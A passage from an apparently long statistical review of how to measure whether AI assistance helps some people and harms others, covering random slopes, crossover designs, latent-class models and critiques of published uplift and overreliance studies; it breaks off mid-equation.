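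Suppose the effect of AI on the log-odds of a correct answer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the study population. Suppose also that one person gets 60% of questions right without AI and 40% with it, which is an effect of −0.81. The next table shows how the model's estimate of this person's effect depends on the number of questions.

| Questions in each condition | Weight on own result | Partially pooled estimate | Probability that AI lowers this person's success |
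|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | +0.14 | 42% |
| 20 | 61% | −0.29 | 72% |
| 200 | 94% | −0.73 | Over 99% |

With five questions in each condition, the model estimates that the person benefits slightly from AI, even though they did worse with it. This is reasonable, since someone who benefits could easily get three out of five without AI and two out of five with it.

Partial pooling gives better estimates for individuals, but counting the negative estimates gives the wrong share of people harmed. In this population, 27% of people truly have a negative effect if effects are normally distributed. With 20 questions in each condition, about 31% of the estimates would be negative without pooling, because noise spreads them out. With partial pooling, only about 21% would be negative, because pooling pulls the estimates towards the mean. Researchers should instead calculate the share from the estimated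 mean and standard deviation of the effect across people.

### What each design can identify

A parallel-arm trial can't measure person slopes without strong assumptions, because nobody works in both conditions. The control group's results depend on people's intercepts, and the AI group's results depend on the sum of each person's intercept and slope. If σ0 is the standard deviation of the intercepts, σ1 that of the slopes, and ρ the correlation between them, then

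variance between people with AI = σ0² + σ1² + 2ρσ0σ1.

The trial can estimate the left side from the AI group and σ0 from the control group, but this leaves one equation for two unknowns, σ1 and ρ. Suppose people's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and the average effect is 0.5. If σ1 is zero, everyone gains 0.5. But σ1 could also be 0.8 with ρ = −0.4. The variance with AI would still be 1 + 0.64 − 0.64 = 1, but 27% of people would lose. The two populations would produce the same data, as would a population with any other value of σ1 from 0 to 2 and a suitable ρ.

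Statistical software may still report a standard deviation for the slopes. In a parallel-arm trial, that number comes largely from an assumption, such as a correlation of zero, or, in a Bayesian analysis, from the prior, which is a distribution of the values the researchers consider plausible before seeing the data.

A parallel-arm trial can still show whether the effect varies with a moderator such as prior skill, but not how much it varies among people with the same skill. It can also estimate task slopes, because some people attempt each task with AI and others without it.

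A crossover design with many questions can estimate person slopes. Each person has a success rate in each condition, and the difference in log-odds between the two conditions is that person's slope plus b1 plus noise. The number of questions determines roughly how much noise to expect. If people's observed effects have a variance of 1.06 and noise accounts for 0.42 of it, the remaining 0.64 is real variation between people, so the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.8. This only works if the questions with AI are no easier than those without it, or if enough other people have answered the same questions for the model to correct for difficulty.

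Even then, the estimate is quite uncertain. With 50 people and 20 questions in each condition, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation would run from about 0.5 to 1.0. If the average effect were known to be 0.5 and effects were normally distributed, the share of people harmed could be between about 14% and 31%.

Even if everyone works in both conditions, one task per condition is not enough to show which people gain from AI. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, a re-analysis of a teaching trial, describes a crossover in which one group of students had an AI-supported lesson at home while another had an active-learning class, and the groups swapped the following week. This design compares the two methods fairly on average, but a student who did better in the AI week may have found that week's topic easier.

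### Order and carry-over effects

People get better with practice and worse when they are tired, so the order of the two conditions matters. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), online workers answered 12 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics or moral reasoning, three alone and then nine with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned questions to the two phases, which balanced their difficulty, but everyone worked alone first. If practice improved people's answers, anyone comparing the phases would mistake that improvement for an effect of AI.

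Randomising the order removes this bias from the average effect. Suppose practice adds 0.3 to everyone's log-odds in the second half of a study. The effect of AI will look 0.3 too large for people who use AI second and 0.3 too small for people who use it first. These errors cancel in the average if the groups are equally large, but they remain in each person's estimate. Even if AI affected everyone equally, the slopes would appear to have a standard deviation of 0.3 unless the model included a term for the second half. If some people improve more with practice than others, that term isn't enough, and it is better for each person to switch between conditions many times.

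Carry-over is harder to correct because it depends on which condition came first. Suppose AI adds 0.5 to people's log-odds while they use it, and what they learn from it adds 0.3 to their later work without it. People who use AI first will show an effect of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and those who use it second will show the full 0.5. The average of the two is 0.35, which is below the true effect of 0.5, and people seem to benefit unequally even though the benefit is the same for everyone. Researchers can avoid carry-over by analysing only the first half of the study, but the study then becomes a parallel-arm trial and loses the information about slopes. A break between conditions can reduce tiredness, but it doesn't remove the effect of what people learned from AI.

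A person's slope may also change during the study. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found tentative evidence that combining people with AI worked better when participants learned whether their answers were right. If this feedback teaches people when to trust the AI, a single slope will average their early mistakes with their later, better judgement. An interaction between AI access and question number would show whether the effect changes.

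Chang and colleagues also tested whether answering a question alone first changes how people use AI. Some people could use the chatbot immediately, while others had to answer the question themselves first. People did better with OpenAI's GPT-4o than with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, by 9 percentage points when they could use the chatbot immediately and by 5 when they had to answer first. A prior attempt may therefore make the choice of model matter less, but each condition had different participants, and the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

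### Reading a distribution of slopes

Suppose a well-designed crossover study finds an average effect of 0.5 and a slope standard deviation of 0.8. If effects are normally distributed, zero is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 standard deviations below the mean, so about 27% of people have a negative effect. The middle 95% of people have effects from about −1.1 to 2.1. For somebody who would succeed half the time without AI, those effects correspond to success rates with AI of about 26% to 89%.

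This range describes how the effect varies across people, so it is not a confidence interval for the average effect. Even if a very large study estimated the average of 0.5 almost exactly, 27% of people would still lose. Some of those losses would be trivial, but about 19% of people would have an effect of −0.2 or worse, which is a fall of at least five percentage points from a starting rate of 50%.

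The 27% depends heavily on the assumption of normality. All of the following distributions have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8:

| Distribution of effects | Share with a negative effect |
|---|---|
| Normal | 27% |
| Half of people at −0.3, half at 1.3 | 50% |
| 80% of people at 0.1, 20% at 2.1 | 0% |

Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, the mean and standard deviation show only that the share of people harmed is between zero and about 72%. A study that reports them has good evidence that people respond differently, but much weaker evidence about how many are harmed.

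Normality is hard to check from the data. With 20 questions per condition, much of the variation in people's own results is noise, which tends to look like a bell curve whatever the real effects are. Partial pooling also pulls estimates towards the mean and can blur two separate groups into one. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) criticises earlier mathematical work on combining people and AI for relying on strong assumptions such as normality. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, 2026) addresses a similar concern in tests of AI models, studying when small or non-normal sets of models make ability estimates misleading. Latent-class models are an alternative if users fall into distinct types.

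### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial that produced the cell-culture results. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off, and 76 to use the internet alone. After four hours of training in using AI, which everyone received, participants worked without human guidance in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed their work did not know who had AI.

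The trial's five tasks together modelled the main laboratory skills needed to make a virus, using harmless substitutes. The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with AI achieved this (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial could not rule out a large benefit or a large loss.

| Task | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | One-sided p-value |
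|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | 0.33 |
| Cell culture (core) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | 0.75 |
| Virus production (core) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | 0.29 |

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it (p = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because having AI may have influenced who kept attending.

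The trial had low statistical power because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the actual success rate without AI, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

### What the Active Site models allow to vary

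After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian mixed-effects model. In the notation above, the model they describe is

logit P(success) = b0 + b1·AI + person intercept + task intercept + task slope·AI.

The model lets people differ in skill, tasks differ in difficulty, and AI help more on some tasks than on others. It has no person slope, so it assumes that AI has the same effect on everyone's log-odds on a given task. Adding one would have achieved little, since each participant worked in only one condition.

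The model estimates a risk ratio of 1.42 for a hypothetical new task of the same kind, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of a benefit. The interval reflects uncertainty about the effect on a new task, not variation between people, so it doesn't show that some participants became 2.62 times as likely to succeed while others became less likely to.

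Five tasks are also very few for estimating how much the effect varies between tasks, so the interval depends partly on the prior. The tasks were not independent either, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. An AI that helped only with cell culture would have raised success at both.

The person intercepts clearly improved the model. Hong and colleagues compared models by their expected log predictive density (ELPD), which measures how well a model predicts data it wasn't fitted to, with higher values being better. The model with person intercepts scored −309.0, and a similar one without them scored −362.7. This is good evidence that people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at other tasks, but it doesn't show that AI helped some people more than others.

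Because few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers also looked at partial progress. They divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded the furthest step each person reached. For 21 of the 22 steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. These 21 results are not independent, since everyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones.

The researchers fitted an ordinal regression, which is logistic regression for ordered stages, to each task separately. It gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The model assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting beyond each step by the same amount for every step and every person. If AI mainly helped people get started, a single odds ratio would understate that benefit and overstate the benefit at the end. This may have happened in molecular cloning,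 where the AI group was ahead until the last step but slightly behind in final success.

### The subgroup tests at Active Site

Hong and colleagues tested for moderators only in the cell culture task, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. Each ratio below is the factor by which AI's odds ratio changes when a characteristic increases by one standard deviation. A ratio of 1 means no change.

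| Characteristic | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Prior AI experience | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |
| YouTube searches | 0.66 | 0.27 to 1.65 | 0.38 |

None of these results is significant, but they don't show that AI helped everyone equally. The success rates in cell culture give an overall odds ratio of about 1.8. If the estimate for prior AI experience were right, the odds ratio would be about 3.1 for someone one standard deviation below average in AI experience and about 1.0 for someone one standard deviation above. The trial could not distinguish a difference this large from no difference. Judging by the widths of the intervals for reasoning and prior experience, it had an 80% chance of detecting a moderator only if a one-standard-deviation change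 in it changed AI's odds ratio by a factor of about 2.7 to 3.5.

The timing of the measurements is another weakness. The researchers collected the baseline surveys at the fifth session, after people had already worked with or without AI for several sessions, and gave the reasoning test at the end, when only 127 people took it. The number of YouTube searches is not a moderator, because access to AI may have changed how often people searched.

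Nonverbal reasoning illustrates the difference between intercepts and slopes. Each additional standard deviation of reasoning ability nearly doubled the odds of success at cell culture, with odds ratios of 1.95 in the internet group and 1.84 in the AI group. Better reasoners were more likely to succeed but showed no sign of gaining more or less from AI.

### Separate abilities alone and with AI

Item response theory, which test designers use to estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty together, is closely related to mixed-effects regression. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) describes its basic form, which is equivalent to

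logit P(correct) = skill − difficulty.

Skill corresponds to b0 plus the person intercept, and difficulty to the task intercept with its sign reversed. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, extend this approach by giving each person two abilities, one for working alone (θ) and one for working with AI (κ). In simplified form,

logit P(correct alone) = θ − difficulty

logit P(correct with AI) = κ − difficulty.

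The difference κ − θ is the effect of AI on that person, which equals b1 plus the person's random slope. Giving each person two abilities is therefore equivalent to giving them a random intercept and a random slope. If θ and κ each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.68, the effect has a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the earlier example. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation would be about 0.45, and if the average effect were 0.5, about 13% of people would do worse with AI.

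Riedl and Weidmann applied their model to 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. On the project page, they report that GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. They also report that people with lower ability gained most, although those with higher ability still did best overall. The data probably come from *ChatBench*, since the AI models are the same and the subjects also include physics and moral reasoning. If so, each person answered only nine questions with AI, and some answered only three without it, so estimates for individuals would rely heavily on partial pooling.

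Part of the evidence for two abilities is a model comparison. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that separating the abilities improved the ELPD by 50.9, with a standard error of 10.2. Whether this shows unequal uplift depends on what the one-ability model assumed about gains from AI. If it already gave everyone the same gain, the improvement means that gains differ between people. If it allowed no gain, an equal gain for everyone could also explain the improvement.

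Another result does suggest that gains differ. People who were better at inferring what others know and adapting to it (theory of mind) did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. Riedl and Rosas also say that AI gave no benefit to people with a theory-of-mind score of zero. The estimated effect for them was −0.07, but the interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so AI might have halved or doubled their odds of a correct answer.

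Each person worked with only one AI model, so κ combines their general ability to use AI with how well they worked with that particular model. Riedl and Rosas note that this design can't separate the two. Measuring general ability would require each person to work with several models.

### What two abilities reveal about overreliance

A person's κ alone does not show whether they rely too much on AI. A low κ can come from accepting wrong answers, rejecting right ones or writing poor prompts, and someone with a high κ may still rely too much on the AI. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of questions, and two people each score 74% with it. One correctly answers 85% of the questions the AI gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. The other correctly answers 92.5% of the first group and none of the second. They would have about the same κ, but the second person never catches the AI's mistakes.

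Riedl and Weidmann's gains of 29 and 23 points are relative to people working without AI, so "synergy" in their title doesn't mean that people with AI beat the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an analysis of 106 experiments, makes both comparisons. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but significantly worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. In *ChatBench*, people with GPT-4o likewise did worse on mathematics than GPT-4o by itself. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* defines synergy by patterns of reliance, which fits questions about overreliance better than a comparison of average scores.

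Riedl and Weidmann's data contain more direct evidence on reliance, because they include questions that the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Rosas report that people still did better on these questions with AI than without it, by 0.80 on the log-odds scale (95% interval 0.59 to 1.01). That would raise the accuracy of someone who is right 30% of the time alone to about 49%. People who gained more on questions the AI could solve also tended to gain more on those it could not, with a correlation of 0.80. If people differed mainly in how readily they copied the AI, this correlation should be negative, because copying helps on questions the AI can solve and hurts on those it cannot.

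This is fairly good evidence that people did not simply copy the AI, but it does not show that overreliance was rare. A chatbot that usually gets a question wrong may get it right in some conversations, and somebody who copies its answer will then gain on a question the AI supposedly cannot solve. People may also have corrected their own mistakes on a second attempt. The gain of 0.80 is an average, so some people may have done worse on these questions because they accepted wrong answers.

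To measure overreliance for each person, the model would need to extend the AI-correctness interaction in the fact-checking study by giving each person separate slopes for questions the AI gets right and questions it gets wrong. It would also need far more questions per person, because with nine questions and an AI that is right 80% of the time, a participant would see fewer than two wrong answers on average.

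## Latent-class models for unobserved types of user

A normal random slope lets the effect of AI vary continuously between people, but some of the variation may come from distinct types of user. Some people check the AI's answers, some copy them and some ignore them, and there may be few people in between. If a question asked before the trial could separate these types, researchers could use the answer as a moderator. Often no such question exists, because people don't know how they will behave with an unfamiliar tool or don't want to admit that they copy. Researchers can instead use a latent-class model to try to infer the types from patterns in the data.

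Types also matter for decisions. Warnings about errors might help people who copy the tool's output, while people who ignore a good tool may need training. An average slope, or even a bell curve of slopes, does not show how many people need each kind of help.

### Three types and a bell curve

Suppose AI adds 20 points to the scores of 60% of people, makes no difference to 25%, and costs the other 15% 30 points. The average effect is

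0.6 × 20 + 0.25 × 0 − 0.15 × 30 = 7.5 points,

and the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 20² + 0.15 × 30² − 7.5²) ≈ 17.9 points. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives a very different picture.

| | Three types | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 20 points or more | 60% | 24% |
| Lose anything at all | 15% | 34% |
| Lose 20 points or more | 15% | 6% |
| Lose 30 points or more | 15% | 2% |

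Assuming a bell curve more than doubles the estimated share of people harmed, but misses almost all of the severe harm. A researcher who relied on it would expect many small losses and not look for a minority who do much worse.

### The mixture likelihood

A latent-class model gives each class k three numbers: its share of the population πₖ, its success rate without AI aₖ, and its effect of AI bₖ. The success rate with AI is then aₖ + bₖ. Suppose each person answers n questions in each condition, and person i gets xᵢ right without AI and yᵢ right with it. The probability of that result is

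P(xᵢ, yᵢ) = Σₖ πₖ × Bin(xᵢ; n, aₖ) × Bin(yᵢ; n, aₖ + bₖ),

where Bin(x; n, p) is the binomial probability of x right answers out of n when each has probability p. The formula adds up the classes because nobody knows which one the person belongs to. Multiplying these probabilities across everyone in the study gives the likelihood, and the estimates are the values of πₖ, aₖ and bₖ that make it as large as possible.

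The model assumes that everyone in a class has the same two success rates. If people vary in skill but AI affects them all equally, fitting the model may therefore produce several classes with different baselines and the same effect. These classes would reflect differences in skill, so they are not evidence of unequal uplift.

### Expectation-maximisation on six people

Researchers usually fit latent-class models with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step calculates each person's probability of belonging to each class, given the current parameter estimates. The maximisation step then updates the estimates using those probabilities.

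In the invented data below, six people answer ten questions in each condition. The starting guess is that there are two equally common classes, "gainers" and "losers". Under this guess, both classes get 50% right without AI, but with AI the gainers get 70% and the losers 40%.

| Person | Right without AI | Right with AI | Probability of being a gainer, first round | Probability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
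| A | 4 | 8 | 96% | 99% |
| B | 5 | 9 | 99% | Over 99% |
| C | 5 | 8 | 96% | 98% |
| D | 6 | 6 | 64% | 42% |
| E | 6 | 4 | 13% | 2% |
| F | 7 | 3 | 4% | Under 1% |

Person D gets six right with AI. The probability of this score is 0.200 for a gainer and 0.111 for a loser. The classes start with equal shares and equal baselines, so D's probability of being a gainer is 0.200 ÷ (0.200 + 0.111) = 64%.

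In the maximisation step, the new share of gainers is the average of the six probabilities, or 62%. The new success rates are weighted averages, in which D counts as 0.64 of a gainer and 0.36 of a loser. The algorithm then repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

| | Share of gainers | Gainers, without AI → with AI | Losers, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 50% | 50% → 70% | 50% → 40% |
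| After one round | 62% | 50% → 77% | 64% → 41% |
| At the end | 57% | 48% → 80% | 64% → 41% |

The algorithm never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it may stop at a local maximum rather than the best solution overall. Researchers therefore run it from many starting guesses and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

### Choosing the number of classes

Adding a class never makes the best fit worse, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. A common one is the Bayesian Information Criterion,

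BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + (number of parameters) × ln(number of people),

where lower is better. For the six people above, going from one class to two improves the first term by 5.0. But it also adds three parameters, and so a penalty of 3 × ln 6 ≈ 5.4. The BIC narrowly prefers a single class that gains about eight points, even though the table seems to show two obvious types.

Another way to choose between models is to test how well each predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. *Latent Class Mixture Models of Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Shahn and Madigan, 2017) does this in an analysis of a trial of two HIV treatments. Its model also includes interaction terms, so not every difference between patients has to be represented by separate classes.

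Neither method can show that the classes are real. A result of two or more classes may show only that a single bell curve fits the data badly. Suppose nobody loses from AI, most people gain a little and a few gain a lot, with every amount in between. These gains form one continuous, skewed distribution, but a narrow bell curve plus a wide one fits it better than a single bell curve does, so with enough data the BIC will choose two or more classes. A test with a maximum score can have the same effect, because the scores of strong people bunch together near the top.

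Classes can still be useful as an approximation. *Factors Affecting the Adequacy and Preferability of Semiparametric Groups-Based Approximations* (Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer, 2012) studies models that use groups to approximate continuous differences whose distribution has an unknown shape. The groups in these models are like the bars of a histogram, so it would be a mistake to name them as types of person.

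Researchers need evidence from outside the model to claim that types exist. Muthén gives an example in *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, where poor development in mathematics between grades 7 and 10 predicted dropping out of high school. In an uplift study, a class of people who seem to copy the AI should also accept more planted errors on a new set of questions. The same classes should also appear in a second sample.

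Another difficulty, called label switching, arises because the classes have no natural order. Swapping "gainers" and "losers" throughout the model gives the same likelihood, and with three classes there are six equivalent orderings. This is harmless in a single analysis, but many methods fit the model thousands of times and average the results. If the labels swapped in half of those runs, both classes in the example would appear to gain about five points. Researchers can prevent this by always listing the classes from the smallest effect to the largest, although this works poorly when two effects are close.

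### Uncertain membership

Even when the classes are real and the estimates are exact, the model may not identify which class a person belongs to. In the earlier example population, 60% gain 20 points, 25% are unaffected and 15% lose 30. The table shows the probability of belonging to each class for someone in this population who scores ten points lower with AI than without it, assuming success rates near 50%.

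| Questions in each condition | Gains 20 | Unaffected | Loses 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27% | 55% | 18% |
| 100 | Under 1% | 97% | 3% |

Putting everyone in their most likely class and then comparing the classes makes the classes look more alike than they are. Lan, Kallus and Chou (2026), in *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes*, simulate three equally common classes with effects of −1, 0 and 1, and a signal that identifies a person's class correctly 80% of the time. Of the people whose signal points to the first class, 80% belong there and 10% come from each of the others, so their average effect is −0.8 + 0 + 0.1 = −0.7 instead of −1.

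Counting each person partly in every class, in proportion to their class probabilities, gives a worse estimate here, −0.49. A larger sample does not remove either error.

### What repeated measurement adds

A parallel-arm trial with one pass/fail result per person can't identify classes of people whom assistance affects differently, because a model with any number of classes can reproduce the trial's two success rates. Scores contain more information than pass/fail results, but a two-class model would fit the earlier example equally well whether everybody gained five points or half gained 30 and half lost 20.

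A crossover design records each person's results both with and without AI, but one question in each condition is too few to estimate a two-class model. The shares of the four possible result patterns supply only three independent numbers, and the model has five unknowns. Several questions in each condition make it possible to estimate the classes, but assigning individuals to them requires many more.

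Repeated measurement can also create false classes. A model that doesn't account for carry-over may sort people who used AI first and people who used it second into two types of user, even though they differ only in the order they were assigned.

### Effect classes, behaviour clusters and principal strata

Researchers use words like "type" and "profile" for three different kinds of group.

| Kind of group | What its members share | Whose membership researchers can see |
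|---|---|---|
| Effect class | The size of the effect of AI on them | Nobody's |
| Behaviour cluster | What they did with the AI | The AI group's; the control group has none |
| Principal stratum | What they would do if given AI | The AI group's, but not the control group's |

Describing clusters of behaviour takes few assumptions. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who worked with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation. They grouped similar stretches of activity and found five patterns linked to overreliance. For example, frequent copying and pasting was associated with accepting more misinformation, and careful reading of the task with accepting less. The patterns describe stretches of work, so one person can show several.

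Researchers run into problems when they treat the effect of AI on a behaviour cluster as known. Suppose 60% of an AI group check the AI's answers and score 80 on average, while the other 40% copy them and score 55. The control group averages 60. These data are compatible with both columns of effects below.

| | Score with AI | Score without AI, if both types are equally skilled | Effect | Score without AI, if checkers are more skilled | Effect |
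|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would check (60%) | 80 | 60 | +20 | 70 | +10 |
| Would copy (40%) | 55 | 60 | −5 | 45 | +10 |
| Everyone | 70 | 60 | +10 | 60 | +10 |

AI may have helped both types of user equally, even though copying seems to turn a benefit into a loss in the first column of effects. That column compares each cluster with the whole control group.

Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, make this comparison in a randomised trial of 318 university students. They read the chat logs of the 212 students with access to GPT and sorted the students by how they used it for an assignment. Students who tried problems first, checked the AI's answers or corrected them later did better in an exam than the control group, while those who just adopted its answers showed little benefit. However, students with more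 prior knowledge were more likely to use the AI in these active ways, and they would probably have done better in the exam even without it. Yi and colleagues describe the results as associations, and this comparison can't support a stronger claim.

Principal strata are the right groups for a causal comparison, because people belong to them before the trial begins. *Bayesian Causal Methods for Environmental Accountability Studies with Heterogeneous Effects* describes a stratum as an inherent characteristic that does not depend on which condition a person gets. A fair estimate of the effect on copiers would compare copiers in the AI group with people in the control group who would have copied if given AI. Those people in the control group are hard to identify, and *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, a paper on internet-based therapy, points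 out that doing so always takes assumptions that the data cannot test.

One option is to assume that measured characteristics account for all the relevant differences between strata. *Estimation of heterogeneous principal effects under principal ignorability* (2026) develops this approach. In the example, the assumption means that would-be checkers and would-be copiers with the same pre-test score get the same average result without AI. The method also assumes monotonicity, which here rules out people who would use AI only if assigned to the control group. Monotonicity holds automatically if the control group cannot get AI.

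The earlier calculation of the effect of use relied on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that access to the AI doesn't affect people who don't use it. That assumption doesn't separate checkers from copiers, because both use the AI and it may affect either group.

The remaining option is a mixture model. Researchers know from the AI group what proportion of people check and what proportion copy, so they can treat the control group's scores as a mix of two bell curves in those proportions and try to separate them. *Principal stratification in the Twilight Zone* (Feller, Greif and colleagues, 2016) shows that this often fails. With 200 people and averages half a standard deviation apart, the model was about equally likely to find no difference between the two types, a difference in the wrong direction, or a difference in the right direction. With 2,000 people and averages three quarters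 of a standard deviation apart, it gave a correct answer only about 70% of the time.

These simulations used favorable conditions, because the model was given the size of each stratum and the spread of scores within it. Most uplift studies have far fewer than 2,000 participants, and only the control group's scores help with this step.

### Mix and Match

Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024), in *Mix and Match*, fit a true mixture model to how people respond to AI advice. Each type in the model follows the same series of steps with different settings:

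1. The person forms their own judgement from the facts of the case, such as a loan applicant's income and credit score.
2. The AI gives a yes/no recommendation and states how confident it is.
3. The person combines the AI's confidence with their own to estimate how likely the recommendation is to be right.
4. The person weighs the expected value of accepting the recommendation against that of rejecting it, given how bad they think a wrong decision would be.
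5. The person accepts or rejects. A "sensitivity" setting determines how consistently they choose the better option.

Lu and colleagues applied the model to three existing datasets, in which people used AI advice to predict loan defaults, diabetes and income. They estimated it with a version of expectation-maximisation and chose the number of types with the BIC.

| Task | Type | Perceived penalty for a wrong decision | Sensitivity | Share |
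|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | I | 0.81 | 2.41 | 26% |
| Diabetes | II | 0.92 | 4.72 | 74% |
| Loans | I | 0.44 | 3.24 | 29% |
| Loans | II | 0.52 | 4.73 | 38% |
| Loans | III | 0.66 | 7.25 | 33% |
| Income | I | 0.61 | 1.83 | 13% |
| Income | II | 0.93 | 4.40 | 87% |

In each task, the types that worry more about mistakes also respond more sharply to confidence. Type I is more willing to accept a recommendation that is probably wrong.

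The researchers then compared the model with six other methods at predicting decisions they had held back. It assigned the most accurate probabilities in all three tasks, with a negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 0.491 for loans, 0.413 for diabetes and 0.656 for income, compared with 0.515, 0.446 and 0.704 for the next best methods. It did less well at predicting the decision itself, where it was the most accurate method for diabetes, at 77.0% compared with 75.4%, but slightly less accurate than others for loans and income.

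These results show that the model predicts well, but they don't show that people fall into types. Lu and colleagues tried two to six types but not one, so their BIC comparison could not test whether a single type fit better. The six other methods also differ from theirs in more than the number of types. A one-type version of the same model would have been the most informative comparison.

The model also assigns a mix of types to each decision rather than to each person, so the same person can resemble Type I on one case and Type II on the next. The 74% in the table therefore does not mean that 74% of people are cautious, although the researchers label it as a share of the population. Because the model describes when people accept advice, it cannot show whether either type does better with AI than without it.

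### Groups without a mixture model

Other studies report types of AI user without fitting a model that could have shown there were no distinct types. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 40 freelance developers to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. The offloading score is the share of work steps that AI saved each developer. The study calculates it by having a language model replace each step done with AI with the steps an average person would have needed without it. If a developer took 150 steps and the estimated total without AI is 200, the score is 0.25.

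The researchers also asked the developers ten questions about how their own code worked. They point out three clusters on a graph of AI reliance and code understanding: developers who relied little on AI, those who relied on it heavily and understood their code poorly, and those who relied on it moderately or heavily and still understood their code well. Some in the last group said they had used AI to build features they did not know how to build themselves, so the researchers suggest that heavy reliance may be appropriate for learning.

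This is a reasonable idea to test, but the evidence for separate clusters is weak. The paper describes no clustering model, and the interviews used to interpret the clusters covered two people from each. Across all 40 developers, reliance and understanding were barely correlated (−0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out the 30% of developers who were high on both. But leaving out that group would produce a correlation of about −0.4 even if the two measures were unrelated and evenly spread.

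Everyone in the study used AI, and a language model estimated the steps an average person would have taken without it. The clusters therefore describe behaviour, and nobody knows which of these developers AI helped.

Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 students with 20 statements about using AI for writing, divided into four scales. Hossain assigned each student the type matching their highest-scoring scale, provided that the score was at least 5 out of 7. Of the students, 34.3% were "strategic" users, who use AI deliberately and check its output; 30.9% were "instrumental" users, who use it for limited tasks such as rephrasing; 30.4% were "dialogic" users, who treat it as a thinking partner; and 4.5% were "dependent" users, who hand over the writing with little scrutiny.

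This rule is not a latent-class model. A student who scores 6.1 on one scale and 6.0 on another gets a single label, with no measure of how uncertain it is. The rule would also produce types from any set of answers, even if the students differed only by degree. Hossain's own factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people answer alike, put the instrumental and dialogic statements together, so those two types may not be distinct. The rule also gave every student in the survey a type of AI reliance, although about 13% of those who answered an open question said they refuse to use AI on principle.

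### Latent classes in randomised experiments

No published uplift trial appears to have fitted a latent-class model to the effect of AI assistance, but medical researchers have used latent classes to study treatment effects. Lan and colleagues cite a study of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, in which a treatment had no significant effect on deaths overall but the response differed between latent classes of patient.

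They applied the method to an experiment at Netflix with about 24 million users, which tested new systems for recommending what to watch. They used what people had watched before the experiment to infer five states of viewing behaviour, such as rewatching old favourites. The new systems clearly increased the number of active days among highly engaged users, but there was little evidence that they benefited people who were inactive or rewatching. Active days are a very different outcome from task performance, but the method would suit an uplift trial because it works in a parallel-arm design.

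In an uplift trial, researchers could first watch everyone do some research with an ordinary search engine and estimate how likely each person is to be a checker. Suppose that one group of participants has an 80% chance of being checkers and gains 13 points from AI, while another has a 30% chance and gains 3. If c is the effect on checkers and d the effect on everyone else, then

0.8c + 0.2d = 13

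0.3c + 0.7d = 3,

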